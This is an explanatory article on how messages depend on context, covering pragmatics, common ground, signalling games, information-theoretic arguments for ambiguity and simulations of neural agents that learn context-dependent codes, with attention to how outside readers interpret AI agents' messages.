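# Interpreting AI messages that depend on their context

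## What it means for a message to depend on its context

A message depends on its context when a reader needs something besides the message to tell what it means. Much everyday language is like this. Someone standing on a lawn who hears "we need to cut it" will probably think of a mower. At a birthday party, the same words are a request for a cake knife. *Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints* (Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) uses these two scenes to introduce a simulation of how such messages arise. It adapts them from an example by the philosopher John Searle, who wrote about cutting grass and cutting cake.

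Messages to and from AI systems depend on context in the same way. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software and exchanging messages with people or other agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". An agent can receive and parse this correctly and still be unable to tell whether the traveller means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. The paper compares 18 communication standards for agents. Most handle delivery and format well but offer little help with checking that the sender and receiver understand a message the same way. A person who reads the agents' messages afterwards may have even less context than the agents did.

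### What counts as context

Context is everything outside the message that affects its meaning, including the available options, the task, earlier exchanges and agreed conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) sorts the relevant facts into those about the utterance (who spoke, when and where), the speaker's intentions, the beliefs the parties share, and social institutions such as promising. A context feature is one identifiable part of the context that narrows the message's meaning, such as the cake on the table.

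Linguists divide the study of meaning into semantics and pragmatics. Semantics covers what expressions mean under the conventional rules of a language, whoever uses them. Pragmatics covers how particular speakers use expressions on particular occasions, and what listeners infer from the circumstances. For example, if you invite someone to lunch and they reply, "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for," you can infer that they are declining.

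Philosophers use "ambiguous" more strictly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves it for expressions with several meanings in the language itself, like "bat". "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is not ambiguous in this sense, because its meaning is clear even though it doesn't specify which sister. The word "I" is not ambiguous either. It has a single meaning (roughly, whoever is speaking) but refers to a different person depending on who says it. Words such as "I", "this", "it", "here" and "today" are indexicals, which always need a situation to refer to anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, "bat" has a short, fixed list of meanings, while a sentence containing "you" can have a virtually unlimited range of contents.

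All of these affect a reader who has only the message in much the same way, because each leaves several possible meanings open. Whatever the cause, a message is ambiguous out of context when it has several likely meanings for a reader who sees nothing else. Główka and colleagues use "ambiguity" just as broadly. A message can be ambiguous in this sense without confusing the people it was meant for. The guests at the party know what "it" is, so the speaker has good reason not to explain it.

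Searle used "cut" to make a different point, which challenges the idea that a message can be clear entirely by itself. As Recanati (2002) recounts in *The limits of expressibility*, Searle held that "cut" is literal and unambiguous in both "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". Yet someone who was told to cut the grass and stabbed it with a knife would not have obeyed. Listeners work out the right kind of cutting from unstated assumptions, just as a customer who orders a steak doesn't specify that it shouldn't be encased in concrete. On Searle's account there are indefinitely many such assumptions, and any phrase that spells one out brings in more. Recanati finds this hard to reconcile with a principle Searle had defended earlier, that whatever a speaker can mean, some sentence can say in full. Whether or not that principle holds, "clear alone" can in practice only mean clear to a reader with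 the ordinary background, because a reader with no background at all could not understand any message.

### Common ground and convention

Some context belongs to only one party. People can talk in shorthand because of the context they share, their common ground, which *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines as everything the members of a group take themselves to have in common, whether they know it, believe it, perceive it or merely assume it. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but Fred cannot say "shall we meet her train?" to Barney and count on being understood. He could if she had emailed them jointly. Two AI agents that each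 have the same file, with no sign that the other has it, are like Fred and Barney after the separate emails.

Scholars disagree about how much mutual awareness this takes. On one formulation, everyone must have the information, have the information that everyone has it, and so on without end. Clark thinks this is hopeless as an account of what goes on in anyone's head, because four rounds of it for a group of ten already come to more than 11,000 propositions. The philosopher David Lewis instead requires only a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement, that indicates to each party both the fact itself and that the other party has the same evidence. Lewis's version is also easier to apply to machines, since an investigator can look for the basis in a log.

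Clark also distinguishes common ground that people acquire by going through something together from common ground that comes with belonging to a community. "The British Museum is over there" depends on the first kind, because the speaker and listener must both see the street and the pointing finger. "Myocardial infarction" depends on the second, so two doctors who have never met can use the term immediately, while a patient standing beside them may not understand it.

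Community vocabulary of that kind rests on convention, a use of a word or signal that holds because members of a group expect it of each other. The standard analysis is again Lewis's, from his 1969 book *Convention*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following holds, and the whole group has common knowledge that it holds:

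- everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about how people's actions should combine;
- everyone prefers general conformity, so long as nearly everyone else conforms;
- there is some rival regularity that everyone would have preferred in the same way, had nearly everyone followed that one instead.

Driving on the right and saying "dog" rather than "chien" both meet these conditions. The last condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions, in that another choice would also have worked.

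Critics have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and some of their objections matter when the members of the group are machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language. Their words are surely conventional, though they know of no alternative. Ruth Millikan dropped the rationality requirement and treated conventions as patterns that people reproduce mainly because of precedent. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. A program that leaves itself notes in a private shorthand looks like a natural case. Główka and colleagues require much less than Lewis did. In their model, signals are conventional because their pairing with things is arbitrary but has to be consistent. A small neural network can meet that standard, though it would be odd to credit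 one with the common knowledge that Lewis required.

### The signalling game

Lewis also supplied the model that most research on learned communication starts from. His example is the signal to Paul Revere in the American Revolution. The sexton of a church can see whether the British redcoats are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. Revere cannot, but he can see the church belfry. A signalling game runs like this:

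1. The world is in one of several states, and only the sender (the sexton) observes which.
2. The sender chooses a signal from a fixed set, here no lanterns, one or two.
3. The receiver (Revere) sees the signal but not the state, and chooses a response: go home, warn people of an attack by land, or warn them of one by sea.
4. If the response is right for the state, both players get a reward. Otherwise neither does.

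Główka and colleagues write the sender's policy as $f(\sigma \mid s)$, the probability of sending signal $\sigma$ in state $s$, and the receiver's as $g(r \mid \sigma)$, the probability of response $r$ given that signal. Three lantern signals can be paired one to one with three states in six ways, and each works perfectly if Revere reads the lanterns using the same pairing as the sexton. Communication can also fail in a stable way. If the sexton hangs one lantern every night regardless of the state, Revere does best to ignore the belfry, and then the sexton gains nothing by changing the signal.

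Emergent communication is communication whose signals and meanings the agents settle among themselves while learning or working together. To study it, researchers put neural networks in the places of sexton and Revere and let them play many thousands of rounds, adjusting the networks towards whatever earns reward. At the outset, as *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) points out, the messages do not mean anything. Whatever meaning they acquire comes from the pressure to succeed. What the agents end up with is a protocol, a system of signals and rules for using them. (People also design protocols by hand, as with the agent standards that Yuan and colleagues compared.)

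### With and without a set to choose from

In one variant of the game, called a reconstruction game, the receiver must recover the target from the signal alone. In a discrimination game, the receiver also gets a limited set of candidate objects and has to pick out the target. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses the common term "distractors" for the wrong candidates. The full set of candidates makes up nearly all of the context in such a small world.

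*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) distinguishes the reconstruction and discrimination games by what the receiver produces. In reconstruction, the receiver generates an object, or a probability for every possible object, directly from the message, while in discrimination it only has to identify one object in a list. According to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024), early papers often used the two games' names interchangeably, which is unfortunate because the same vocabulary can do badly in one game and well in the other.

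A toy world from Główka and colleagues illustrates this. Its objects have two properties, which we can call shape and colour for illustration. There are three shapes and three colours, which makes nine objects. In each round, three objects picked at random are present, and one of them is the target.

Suppose the sender has only three signals, one for each shape, and the target is the red triangle. In a reconstruction game, "triangle" leaves three candidates, so the receiver will be right a third of the time. In a discrimination game, the receiver's chance depends on the two other objects shown. These come from the remaining eight objects, of which two are triangles, so there are 28 possible pairs. In 15 pairs neither object is a triangle, and the receiver is always right. In 12 pairs one is a triangle, and the receiver is right half the time. In the remaining pair both are triangles, and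 the receiver is right a third of the time. Averaged over all 28 pairs, the receiver is right about 76% of the time, using a third of the signals needed to identify every object exactly.

The receiver can respond correctly without understanding the context. Główka and colleagues point out that a context can help in two separate ways, by giving the parties information and by limiting what the receiver can do. If the only cutting tool within reach is a mower, a listener who hears "we need to cut it" will pick the mower even without knowing what the speaker was looking at. A correct response is therefore weak evidence that the receiver worked out the meaning from the situation.

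### Four situations that are easy to confuse

When someone reports being unable to understand a message, or being able to, at least four different things may be going on.

- The message is clear alone. "The red triangle" identifies one of the nine objects for any reader of English, whatever else is on the table.
- It is clear given the present situation. "The triangle" will do when only one triangle is present, and "over there" will do alongside a pointing finger.
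- It is clear only to those who know a convention. If two trained agents have settled on the signal "k" for the red triangle, an outsider can look at all three objects and be none the wiser.
- It is in a form no person can read. Models can pass each other internal numerical states in place of text, and such latent messages contain no words to look up.

These situations call for different remedies. Seeing the table is enough for a reader to understand "the triangle", but understanding "k" takes a glossary, or enough observed rounds to compile one. A string of raw numbers has no ready-made glossary, so the reader needs some tool or test to interpret it. The situations can also combine. If the agents use "k" for triangles of every colour, an outsider needs to know the convention and see the objects. The list doesn't rank messages by how suspicious they are. Doctors' vocabulary shuts out most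 of the public with no intent to hide anything, while a plain English phrase like "do it the usual way" could refer to something that only two parties know about.

Calling a message "interpretable" is incomplete without naming the reader and saying what information that reader has. An opaque message is one that a stated reader, given stated information, cannot interpret, and the same message may be transparent to somebody else. Clark gives ordinary human examples. A judge has to choose words that both attorneys and jurors will understand, while spies passing on secrets in company want their listeners to differ as much as possible in what they understand. The claim that "the agents' messages are interpretable" needs separate evidence depending on whether it means that the receiving agent responds correctly, that an engineer with the full logs can follow the messages, or that a member of the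 public can follow them without preparation.

### Neighbouring questions

Interpreting a message is also different from interpreting the workings of the model that sent it. Revere needs to know what two lanterns stand for, but he doesn't need to know anything about the sexton's brain. Similarly, an observer could compile a complete dictionary of the signals between two trained agents without knowing how the networks compute them, or trace that computation in detail without establishing what a signal means to the receiver. The distinction is less clear for latent messages, which are themselves part of the sender's internal state.

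Understanding a message also doesn't establish that it is true. If Wilma tells Betty that Fred snores, Betty can understand the message and still suspect that Wilma is lying or mistaken. Even an assumption that two people share can be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might be common ground between Fred and Barney that Napoleon was Greek. In Lewis's game, the sexton and Revere want exactly the same outcome, so the sexton has no motive to deceive, though he could still misjudge what he sees in the dark. An AI system and whoever reads its messages are not guaranteed to share interests in this way.

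The context may also be unreliable. A context feature is reliable if it is true, available to the reader, and the one the sender relied on, and any of these conditions can fail separately. Suppose AI agents are meant to use the home address in a traveller's profile to work out which Springfield the traveller wants a ticket to. The address may be out of date. The profile may be visible to the agent that passed on the request but not to the one making the booking. Or the traveller may have had in mind a conference mentioned the day before, so the ticket is for the wrong city even though the address is correct and both agents can see it.

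## Why good communicators leave out what the context supplies

In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous to somebody who reads its messages out of context, as long as the context carries some information about what people mean. They are responding to the view that ambiguity is a design fault, since it makes listeners guess. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, has cited ambiguity as a reason to doubt that language is well designed for communication.

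### The argument from information

Piantadosi and colleagues measure a listener's uncertainty as entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers (bits) it takes on average to pin down the meaning. For a set of possible meanings $M$, each with probability $P(m)$, it is

$$H(M) = -\sum_{m} P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

Two equally likely meanings give one bit. A listener who also knows the context $C$ faces only the uncertainty that remains within each context, averaged over contexts:

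$$H(M \mid C) = -\sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{m} P(m \mid c)\log_2 P(m \mid c)$$

The argument then goes like this:

1. If the context is informative, $H(M \mid C)$ is smaller than $H(M)$. "Run" could mean a jog, a score or a tear in a stocking, but at a baseball game one of these is far more likely than the others.
2. A listener who has the context needs only $H(M \mid C)$ bits from the message. A fully explicit message repeats things the listener already has.
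3. By Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, nobody can resolve $H(M)$ bits of uncertainty with fewer than $H(M)$ bits of message without sometimes making errors.
4. So a message that carries only what the listener needs will leave a reader without the context unsure.

This argument doesn't depend on grammar or on what the contexts and meanings are, so it applies to lanterns in a belfry as much as to English. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that, because the argument is so general, it predicts only that ambiguity will exist, which was already well known. It also doesn't show that every ambiguous language is efficient, since an ambiguous language may leave out things that the context doesn't supply.

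Svenonius argues in *Language is only used for communication* that Piantadosi and colleagues misread Chomsky, who uses "language" to mean a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. This dispute is about what human language is and doesn't affect the coding argument.

### The toy world in numbers

In the nine-object world from the previous section (three shapes in three colours, with three objects present at random and one of them the target), all nine objects are equally likely to be the target, so naming one takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. Once the receiver can see which three are present, picking one takes $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. The context therefore supplies exactly half of the information, and a sender who always gives both shape and colour uses half of the message to repeat what the receiver can already see.

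A code with three words, one per shape, can carry at most 1.58 bits, which is exactly what the receiver needs to pick one object out of three. Yet with two random distractors, the receiver picks the right object only about 76% of the time, as counted earlier, because the sender names the shape whatever else is on the table. When there are two triangles, for example, "triangle" leaves out the colour the receiver needs to tell them apart.

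A sender who looks at the table first can do better. Suppose she has six words, three for shapes and three for colours, and may use one per round. If the target is the red triangle, she says "red" or "triangle", whichever fits fewer of the objects present. Of the eight other objects, two are triangles, two are red and four are neither, so the 28 possible pairs of distractors divide up like this:

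| The two distractors | Number of pairs | Best word | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is red or a triangle | 6 | Either | 1 |
| One triangle, one unrelated object | 8 | "Red" | 1 |
| One red object, one unrelated object | 8 | "Triangle" | 1 |
| Two triangles | 1 | "Red" | 1 |
| Two red objects | 1 | "Triangle" | 1 |
| One triangle, one red object | 4 | Either | 1/2 |

The average is $(24 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2})/28 = 26/28$, or about 93%. The receiver here picks at random among the objects that fit the word.

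A three-word vocabulary can give perfect accuracy. If the three objects lie in a row and both parties see the row from the same side, "left", "middle" and "right" identify the target every time. This code uses its full capacity of 1.58 bits to pick out one of the three objects and carries no information about what the target looks like.

### What the argument assumes

The case for leaving things out assumes that signaling takes effort, that inference takes little effort, and that the sender and receiver share the context.

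Piantadosi and colleagues add a second argument, about the effort that signals take. Suppose one word is easier to say than another, and their meanings rarely come up in the same situations. Using the easier word for both meanings saves effort whenever the second meaning comes up and has no downside otherwise. Unlike the entropy argument, this one predicts that easy words should have more meanings, which researchers can test with dictionaries.

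They tested whether shorter and more frequent forms have more meanings in English, German and Dutch, using between 65,000 and 311,000 word forms per language, and found that they did in all three. The frequency result is weaker evidence, since a word with more meanings will get more use for that reason alone, but the effect of length remained when they controlled for frequency. About 25,000 English words showed a similar pattern in their number of senses. German syllables went against the prediction, with longer ones appearing in more words. The three languages are also closely related, so the result may not hold in all languages.

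Ambiguity can have causes other than efficiency. Tang (2021), in *Ambiguity Advantage under Meaning Activation*, argues that it could persist even if complexity carried no penalty, because people encounter ambiguous words more often and so learn them more readily. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, shows that even in a signalling game without context, a population can settle into a state where some signals have two meanings and some meanings have two signals. Nobody can do better by deviating alone, so this state persists without helping anyone. Finding ambiguity in a protocol therefore does not show that the ambiguity is efficient.

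The evidence that inference takes little effort comes mainly from human listeners, who use the surrounding conversation and their knowledge of the world very quickly. Speakers behave as if they can rely on this. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, observes that people routinely break the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim "avoid ambiguity" for no apparent communicative purpose. They do avoid some ambiguities, though. In an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues describe, people asked to name a baseball bat tended to add "small" when a larger one was also present, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other object was the animal, even though "bat" alone was just as ambiguous.

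It is less clear how often such guesses go wrong. Piantadosi and colleagues assume, as an approximation, that miscommunication is rare enough to ignore, but they note that researchers who collected real cases of harmful ambiguity could not estimate how common they were. When errors would be serious or the channel is poor, people leave less to guesswork. For example, pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B", which takes longer but is harder to mishear.

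Shared context is the assumption most likely to fail. The entropy argument holds only if both parties have very similar expectations about language and the world and are equally able to use the context. Most of the models below include this assumption.

### How a listener fills the gap

The standard formal account of how listeners recover what a speaker left out is now called the Rational Speech Acts model, which has three parts. Frank and Goodman (2012) set it out in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* for a game much like the toy world, in which a speaker uses one word to pick out one of three objects.

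The literal listener knows what words mean and nothing else. If $|w|$ is the number of objects present that the word $w$ fits, this listener spreads belief evenly over them:

$$L_0(o \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1/|w| & \text{if } w \text{ fits } o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The speaker prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the right object, and dislikes words that take effort:

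$$S(w \mid o) \propto e^{\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid w) - D(w)]}$$

Here $D(w)$ is the penalty for using the word, and $\alpha$ controls how strictly the speaker favors the best word. Frank and Goodman set $\alpha = 1$ and gave all words the same penalty, so their speaker chooses each word that fits with probability proportional to $1/|w|$.

The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that speaker, using Bayes' rule and a prior $P(o)$ for how likely each object was to come up in the first place:

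$$L_1(o \mid w) = \frac{S(w \mid o)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o'} S(w \mid o')\,P(o')}$$

The four difficult pairs in the toy world show what this adds. Suppose a red triangle, a blue triangle and a red circle are on the table, and the speaker says "red". A literal listener is split evenly between the red triangle and the red circle. But a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available:

- For the red triangle, "red" and "triangle" each fit two objects, so the speaker says "red" with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$.
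- For the red circle, "red" fits two objects and "circle" fits one, so the speaker says "red" with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} / (\tfrac{1}{2} + 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$.
- With equal priors, the pragmatic listener therefore gives the red triangle a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} / (\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{3}{5}$.

A listener who could count on the speaker to use a uniquely fitting word whenever one existed would rule out the circle completely. The six-word code would then be right for all 28 pairs instead of 93% of the time. A listener can thus recover some of what a message leaves out by considering what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.

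The prior matters just as much. If the listener has some reason to expect the red circle, and gives it a prior of one half and each triangle a quarter, the probability of the red triangle falls to $\tfrac{3}{7}$, about 43%. The listener's best guess is now the red circle, even though the word and the three objects in view are the same.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, and their bets served as the prior. A third group did the same for an ordinary word such as "blue". The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's average bets and 0.99 with the third's. Many of these predictions were easy, because only one object fitted the word or the word didn't fit at all. Without the predictions of 0 and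 100, the correlation was still 0.87.

The prior alone did not predict what listeners would do (the correlation was 0.19), but combining it with reasoning about the speaker did. However, everyone in the final sample had passed a check on the context, such as counting how many objects were blue, so the results are about people who had taken in the relevant facts. The model also assumes that the speaker and listener share both the objects and the vocabulary.

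### When ambiguity is stable

A population may never settle on a code, even an efficient one. Evolutionary game theory models which codes a population would settle on by letting strategies that do better than average become more common. In Lewis's original game, this process favours codes with one signal per state. Santana (2014), in *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling*, penalised complex signalling strategies and let receivers combine the signal with independent information about the situation. With these changes, evolution favours ambiguous signalling.

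Both changes matter. Santana, answering questions about an early version in *Judges' Queries and Presenter's Replies* (2013), reported that without the contextual information the effect disappears and perfect signallers always take over. The effect also depends on the size of the cost. In populations that started with random strategies, ambiguity had very little advantage at a cost of 0.01, while at about 0.1 almost no population moved towards perfect signalling.

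Mühlenbernd (2020), in *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games*, adds a cost on the other side, for receivers who have to consult the context. The game has four equally likely states, and a cue tells the receiver whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Three types of code can get every message across:

- Perfect signalling uses four signals, one per state, and the receiver can ignore the cue.
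- Full ambiguity uses two signals. Each stands for one state in the first pair and one in the second, and the cue settles which.
- Partial ambiguity uses three signals, only one of which needs the cue.

If only senders expend effort, full ambiguity is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare deviants cannot spread. Perfect signalling isn't stable, because receivers lose nothing by starting to use the cue, and once enough of them do, senders gain by dropping signals. If only receivers expend effort, perfect signalling is stable and full ambiguity isn't. If both do, both codes are stable, but random mutations will eventually dislodge a population from either one. In the long run, the population will spend nearly all its time with the code that takes less effort, which is full ambiguity if signalling takes more effort than disambiguation and perfect signalling if it takes less.

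Mühlenbernd criticises Santana's analysis for covering only the case where senders incur a payoff penalty and receivers don't. As that penalty approaches zero, so does the share of starting points that lead to full ambiguity.

Mühlenbernd simulated populations of 100 agents from random starting strategies under eight combinations of settings, and the compromise code, partial ambiguity, was the most common convention in all eight. In one version of the simulation, however, more than half the runs reached no working convention within 10,000 steps. Partial ambiguity does well because its users and the users of either extreme code understand each other seven times in eight, while users of the two extreme codes understand each other only three times in four. With both costs at 0.01, about 39% of starting mixtures of the three codes end in partial ambiguity and 30% in each of the others. Once the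 two costs differ by more than about 0.03, the largest share of mixtures ends in the extreme code with the lower cost.

People seem warier than these simulated agents. When Mühlenbernd, Wacewicz and Żywiczyński (2022), in *The Evolution of Ambiguity in Sender—Receiver Signaling Games*, had pairs of people play a game with contextual cues, the pairs clearly preferred unambiguous systems, although simulated populations were equally likely to arrive at either kind. An experiment by Winters and colleagues (2018) found conditions in which people do economise. As Główka and colleagues recount it, pairs invented an artificial language to describe objects. When the objects in each context always had the same colour, and the sender could see the receiver's context, the languages stopped encoding colour. When the objects were random, they remained largely independent of context. Human players may need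 to see that a context feature is dependable before they stop mentioning it. (Tests with neural agents are the subject of the next section.)

Context isn't needed for every kind of ambiguity. O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, considers states that lie along a scale, such as the ripeness of fruit, where a nearly right response earns nearly full reward. Say there are 100 states, the reward is 100 minus the distance between the right response and the actual one, and each signal in the vocabulary costs $a$. The best code with $n$ signals cuts the scale into $n$ equal stretches, and the receiver aims for the middle of the one indicated. The average miss is then about $25/n$, and the payoff is

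$$100 - \frac{25}{n} - an$$

This is highest near $n = 5/\sqrt{a}$. At a cost of 1 the best vocabulary has five signals for the 100 states, and at a cost of 5 it has two, which matches O'Connor's figures. "Ripe" covers both perfect fruit and fruit that is almost rotten, because eating it is a tolerable response to either. But "dangerous" can describe a rattlesnake or a scheming colleague, which call for different responses. The receiver has to find out which is meant, so Santana's model fits this case better.

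### When sender and receiver hold different contexts

The left-middle-right code can fail when the sender and receiver don't share the context it relies on. If the receiver sits on the opposite side of the table, left and right swap, and accuracy drops from 100% to a third, even though both use the code correctly from where they sit. Saying "red triangle" instead would avoid the problem.

Brochhagen, in *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, models a sender and receiver who start with different expectations and don't know each other's. There are two states and three messages. Two messages are explicit, each true of only one state, and cost 0.4. The third is short, true of both states, and costs 0.1. Being understood is worth 1. A receiver who gets the short message falls back on a private prior, a sense of which state is more likely. The sender can't see that prior, but has beliefs about it, and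 chooses messages according to

$$\sigma(m \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda\Big[\int P(\theta)\,\rho_0(s \mid m, \theta)\,d\theta - c(m)\Big]\Big)$$

For each prior $\theta$ that the receiver might have, the sender works out the chance $\rho_0$ that the receiver would read message $m$ as state $s$. She averages these chances, weighting each prior by how likely it seems, and subtracts a penalty $c(m)$ for using the message. With $\lambda$ set to 20, she nearly always chooses the message with the higher score. An explicit message is sure to be understood, so it scores $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The short one scores the chance of being understood minus 0.1, so it is better only if that chance is above 70%. If the sender thinks the receiver strongly expects the first state, she will use the short message for that state and an explicit one for the other. If she has no idea what the receiver expects, she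 will be explicit about both.

The sender and receiver then interact repeatedly, and each one's expectations shift towards the states that come up. The sender also sees whether the receiver understood her message and uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the receiver. She learns about the receiver's expectations only from rounds in which she risked sending the short message.

Brochhagen simulated 10,000 pairs with random starting expectations. Senders earned about 0.57 on average in the first round, so using shorthand with a stranger was worse than always being explicit, which would have earned 0.6. After 50 rounds, each pair's expectations had become almost identical. Senders averaged 0.72 when one state came up 90% of the time and 0.61 when the two states were equally common.

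Many senders in the 90% setting still scored well below the best possible 0.87. Some gave up on the short message after it failed early on. Others were too unsure to try it, so they never learned that it would have worked. Brochhagen also tested a bolder sender, who assumes from the start that the receiver is adapting to the same surroundings. She scored 0.87 in the 90% setting but only 0.58 where the states were equally common, slightly worse than if she had never used shorthand.

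In this model, the two parties don't need to share a prior. The sender only needs to predict how the receiver will respond, and even a false belief about what the receiver expects does no harm if the prediction is right. This requires less than Piantadosi and colleagues' assumption of shared expectations, and it lets a pair build up their shared context. However, Brochhagen's agents always recognise which context they are in, and they want the same outcome. He argues that mistakes about the context would only raise the error rate of short messages, so agents would return to explicit ones once the errors outweighed the benefit of brevity, but this assumes that the sender finds out about the errors.

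### What this means for a third party

A third party who reads the messages without the context is less able to interpret them than the receiver. By the entropy argument, a message that carries no more than $H(M \mid C)$ bits leaves this outsider with at least $H(M) - H(M \mid C)$ bits of uncertainty, which is the amount of information the context supplies. In the toy world the minimum is 1.58 bits, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely objects.

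| Code in the toy world | Words | Right with the objects in view | Right from the message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour named in full | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Shape only | 3 | 76% | 33% |
| Shape or colour, whichever fits fewer objects | 6 | 93% | 33% |
| Left, middle or right | 3 | 100% | 11% |

(The first row counts each full name, such as "red triangle", as one word.) The receiver is as accurate with the left-middle-right code as with full names, but an outsider does no better with the code than with no message.

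The information an outsider needs to interpret a message as well as the receiver depends on the code. For the shape code, a record of which objects were present is enough. For the left-middle-right code, the outsider also needs to know how the objects were arranged and where the receiver sat. Brochhagen's short message is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what the receiver expected, which may not be recorded. An outsider with a long record of past rounds could estimate those expectations from how often each state came up. The estimate would be better for later rounds, since the parties' own expectations hadn't settled in the early ones. With O'Connor's kind of ambiguity, the outsider may have nothing more to recover, because if "ripe" covers a range, the receiver never knew the exact state either.

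In all of these models the sender and receiver want the same thing, and their messages still become opaque to outsiders, so opacity alone is poor evidence of concealment. But the sender of an opaque message may still be concealing something. O'Connor describes earlier work by Crawford and Sobel in which a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's gains by being vague, like a man who, when asked his age, says he's not 25 anymore. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* describes people at risk of persecution who hide their meaning from third parties by using ambiguous language that only those with a common background will fully understand, and that leaves them room for denial. Giving an outsider that background would make the message clear, as it would with innocent shorthand, but the outsider would still need other evidence to learn why the sender had left the background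 out.

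## Simulated agents that learn to rely on context

The models in the previous section show which codes would be worth using. Using the nine-object world described earlier, Główka and colleagues asked whether neural networks that start with no code would find a context-dependent one by trial and error.

### The agents

The study compares a target-only sender, which sees only the target, with a context-aware sender, which sees all three objects and knows which one is the target. A signal is a string of ten binary digits, so each sender has 1,024 possible signals for nine objects.

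Both play with the same receiver, which Główka and colleagues deliberately made unable to reason about context. It gives each object present a score $z_o(\sigma)$ for how well the object matches the signal $\sigma$, without comparing the objects with one another. It then picks object $o$ from the context $C$ with probability

$$g(o \mid \sigma, C) = \frac{e^{z_o(\sigma)}}{\sum_{o' \in C} e^{z_{o'}(\sigma)}}$$

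The receiver can therefore never pick an absent object, but the context affects it in no other way. Unlike Frank and Goodman's pragmatic listener, the receiver can't consider what else the sender might have said.

Each pair's fitness is its accuracy minus a charge for vocabulary:

$$F = \text{accuracy} - p \cdot V$$

Here $V$ is the sum of the entropies of the ten digits. A digit that never changes adds nothing, and one that is 0 half the time adds one bit. (The paper's formula averages over the digits, but the reported values exceed 4, which is possible only for a sum.) A code with fewer signals in regular use tends to have a lower $V$, but $V$ is not a count of words. The penalty $p$ was 0, 0.05 or 0.1.

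Training repeatedly adds random noise to the networks' parameters, checks which changes raise fitness, and shifts the parameters toward those that do. Each condition had ten runs of 50,000 iterations.

### Three measures

Target certainty is the best accuracy a reader could reach by guessing the target from the signal alone. Over $n$ rounds, with $\sigma_i$ the signal in round $i$ and $O$ the set of all nine objects, it is

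$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{o \in O} P(T = o \mid \sigma_i)$$

This reader is already a well-informed outsider, who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each object and lacks only the context.

Signal certainty runs in the other direction. It measures how well someone who knows the target $t_i$ could predict the signal:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} P(\sigma \mid t_i)$$

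A low value means the sender has several signals for the same object. These might be synonyms, or the sender might be choosing between them to suit the context.

The last measure has the unwieldy name of maximal contextless interpretation accuracy. It is the share of rounds in which the target is the signal's most likely meaning among the objects present, $c_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[t_i = \arg\max_{o \in c_i} P(T = o \mid \sigma_i)\Big]$$

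"Contextless" is a little misleading, since this reader knows which objects are present and uses that to rule out meanings. If the receiver is more accurate than this reader, it must be using the context for more than ruling out absent objects. The left-middle-right code from the previous section is an extreme case. All nine objects are equally likely to be on the left, so ruling out the six absent ones leaves a one-in-three guess, while a receiver who knows the code is right every time.

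### What the agents settled on

These are the averages over ten runs:

| Sender sees | Penalty | Accuracy | Target certainty | Signal certainty | Contextless interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Whole context | 0 | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Target only | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole context | 0.05 | 97% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| Target only | 0.1 | 94% | 78% | 100% | 94% |
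| Whole context | 0.1 | 89% | 49% | 90% | Not listed |

When vocabulary was not penalized, both senders developed unambiguous codes, so letting a sender see the context was not enough to make its signals ambiguous. The context-aware sender did vary its signals with the context, which is why its signal certainty was 68%, but each signal still stood for one object, so its different signals for the same object were synonyms.

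With a penalty of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 0.88, but target certainty fell to 0.78 for the target-only sender and 0.49 for the context-aware sender. With a penalty of 0.05, only the context-aware sender's code became ambiguous, and only mildly.

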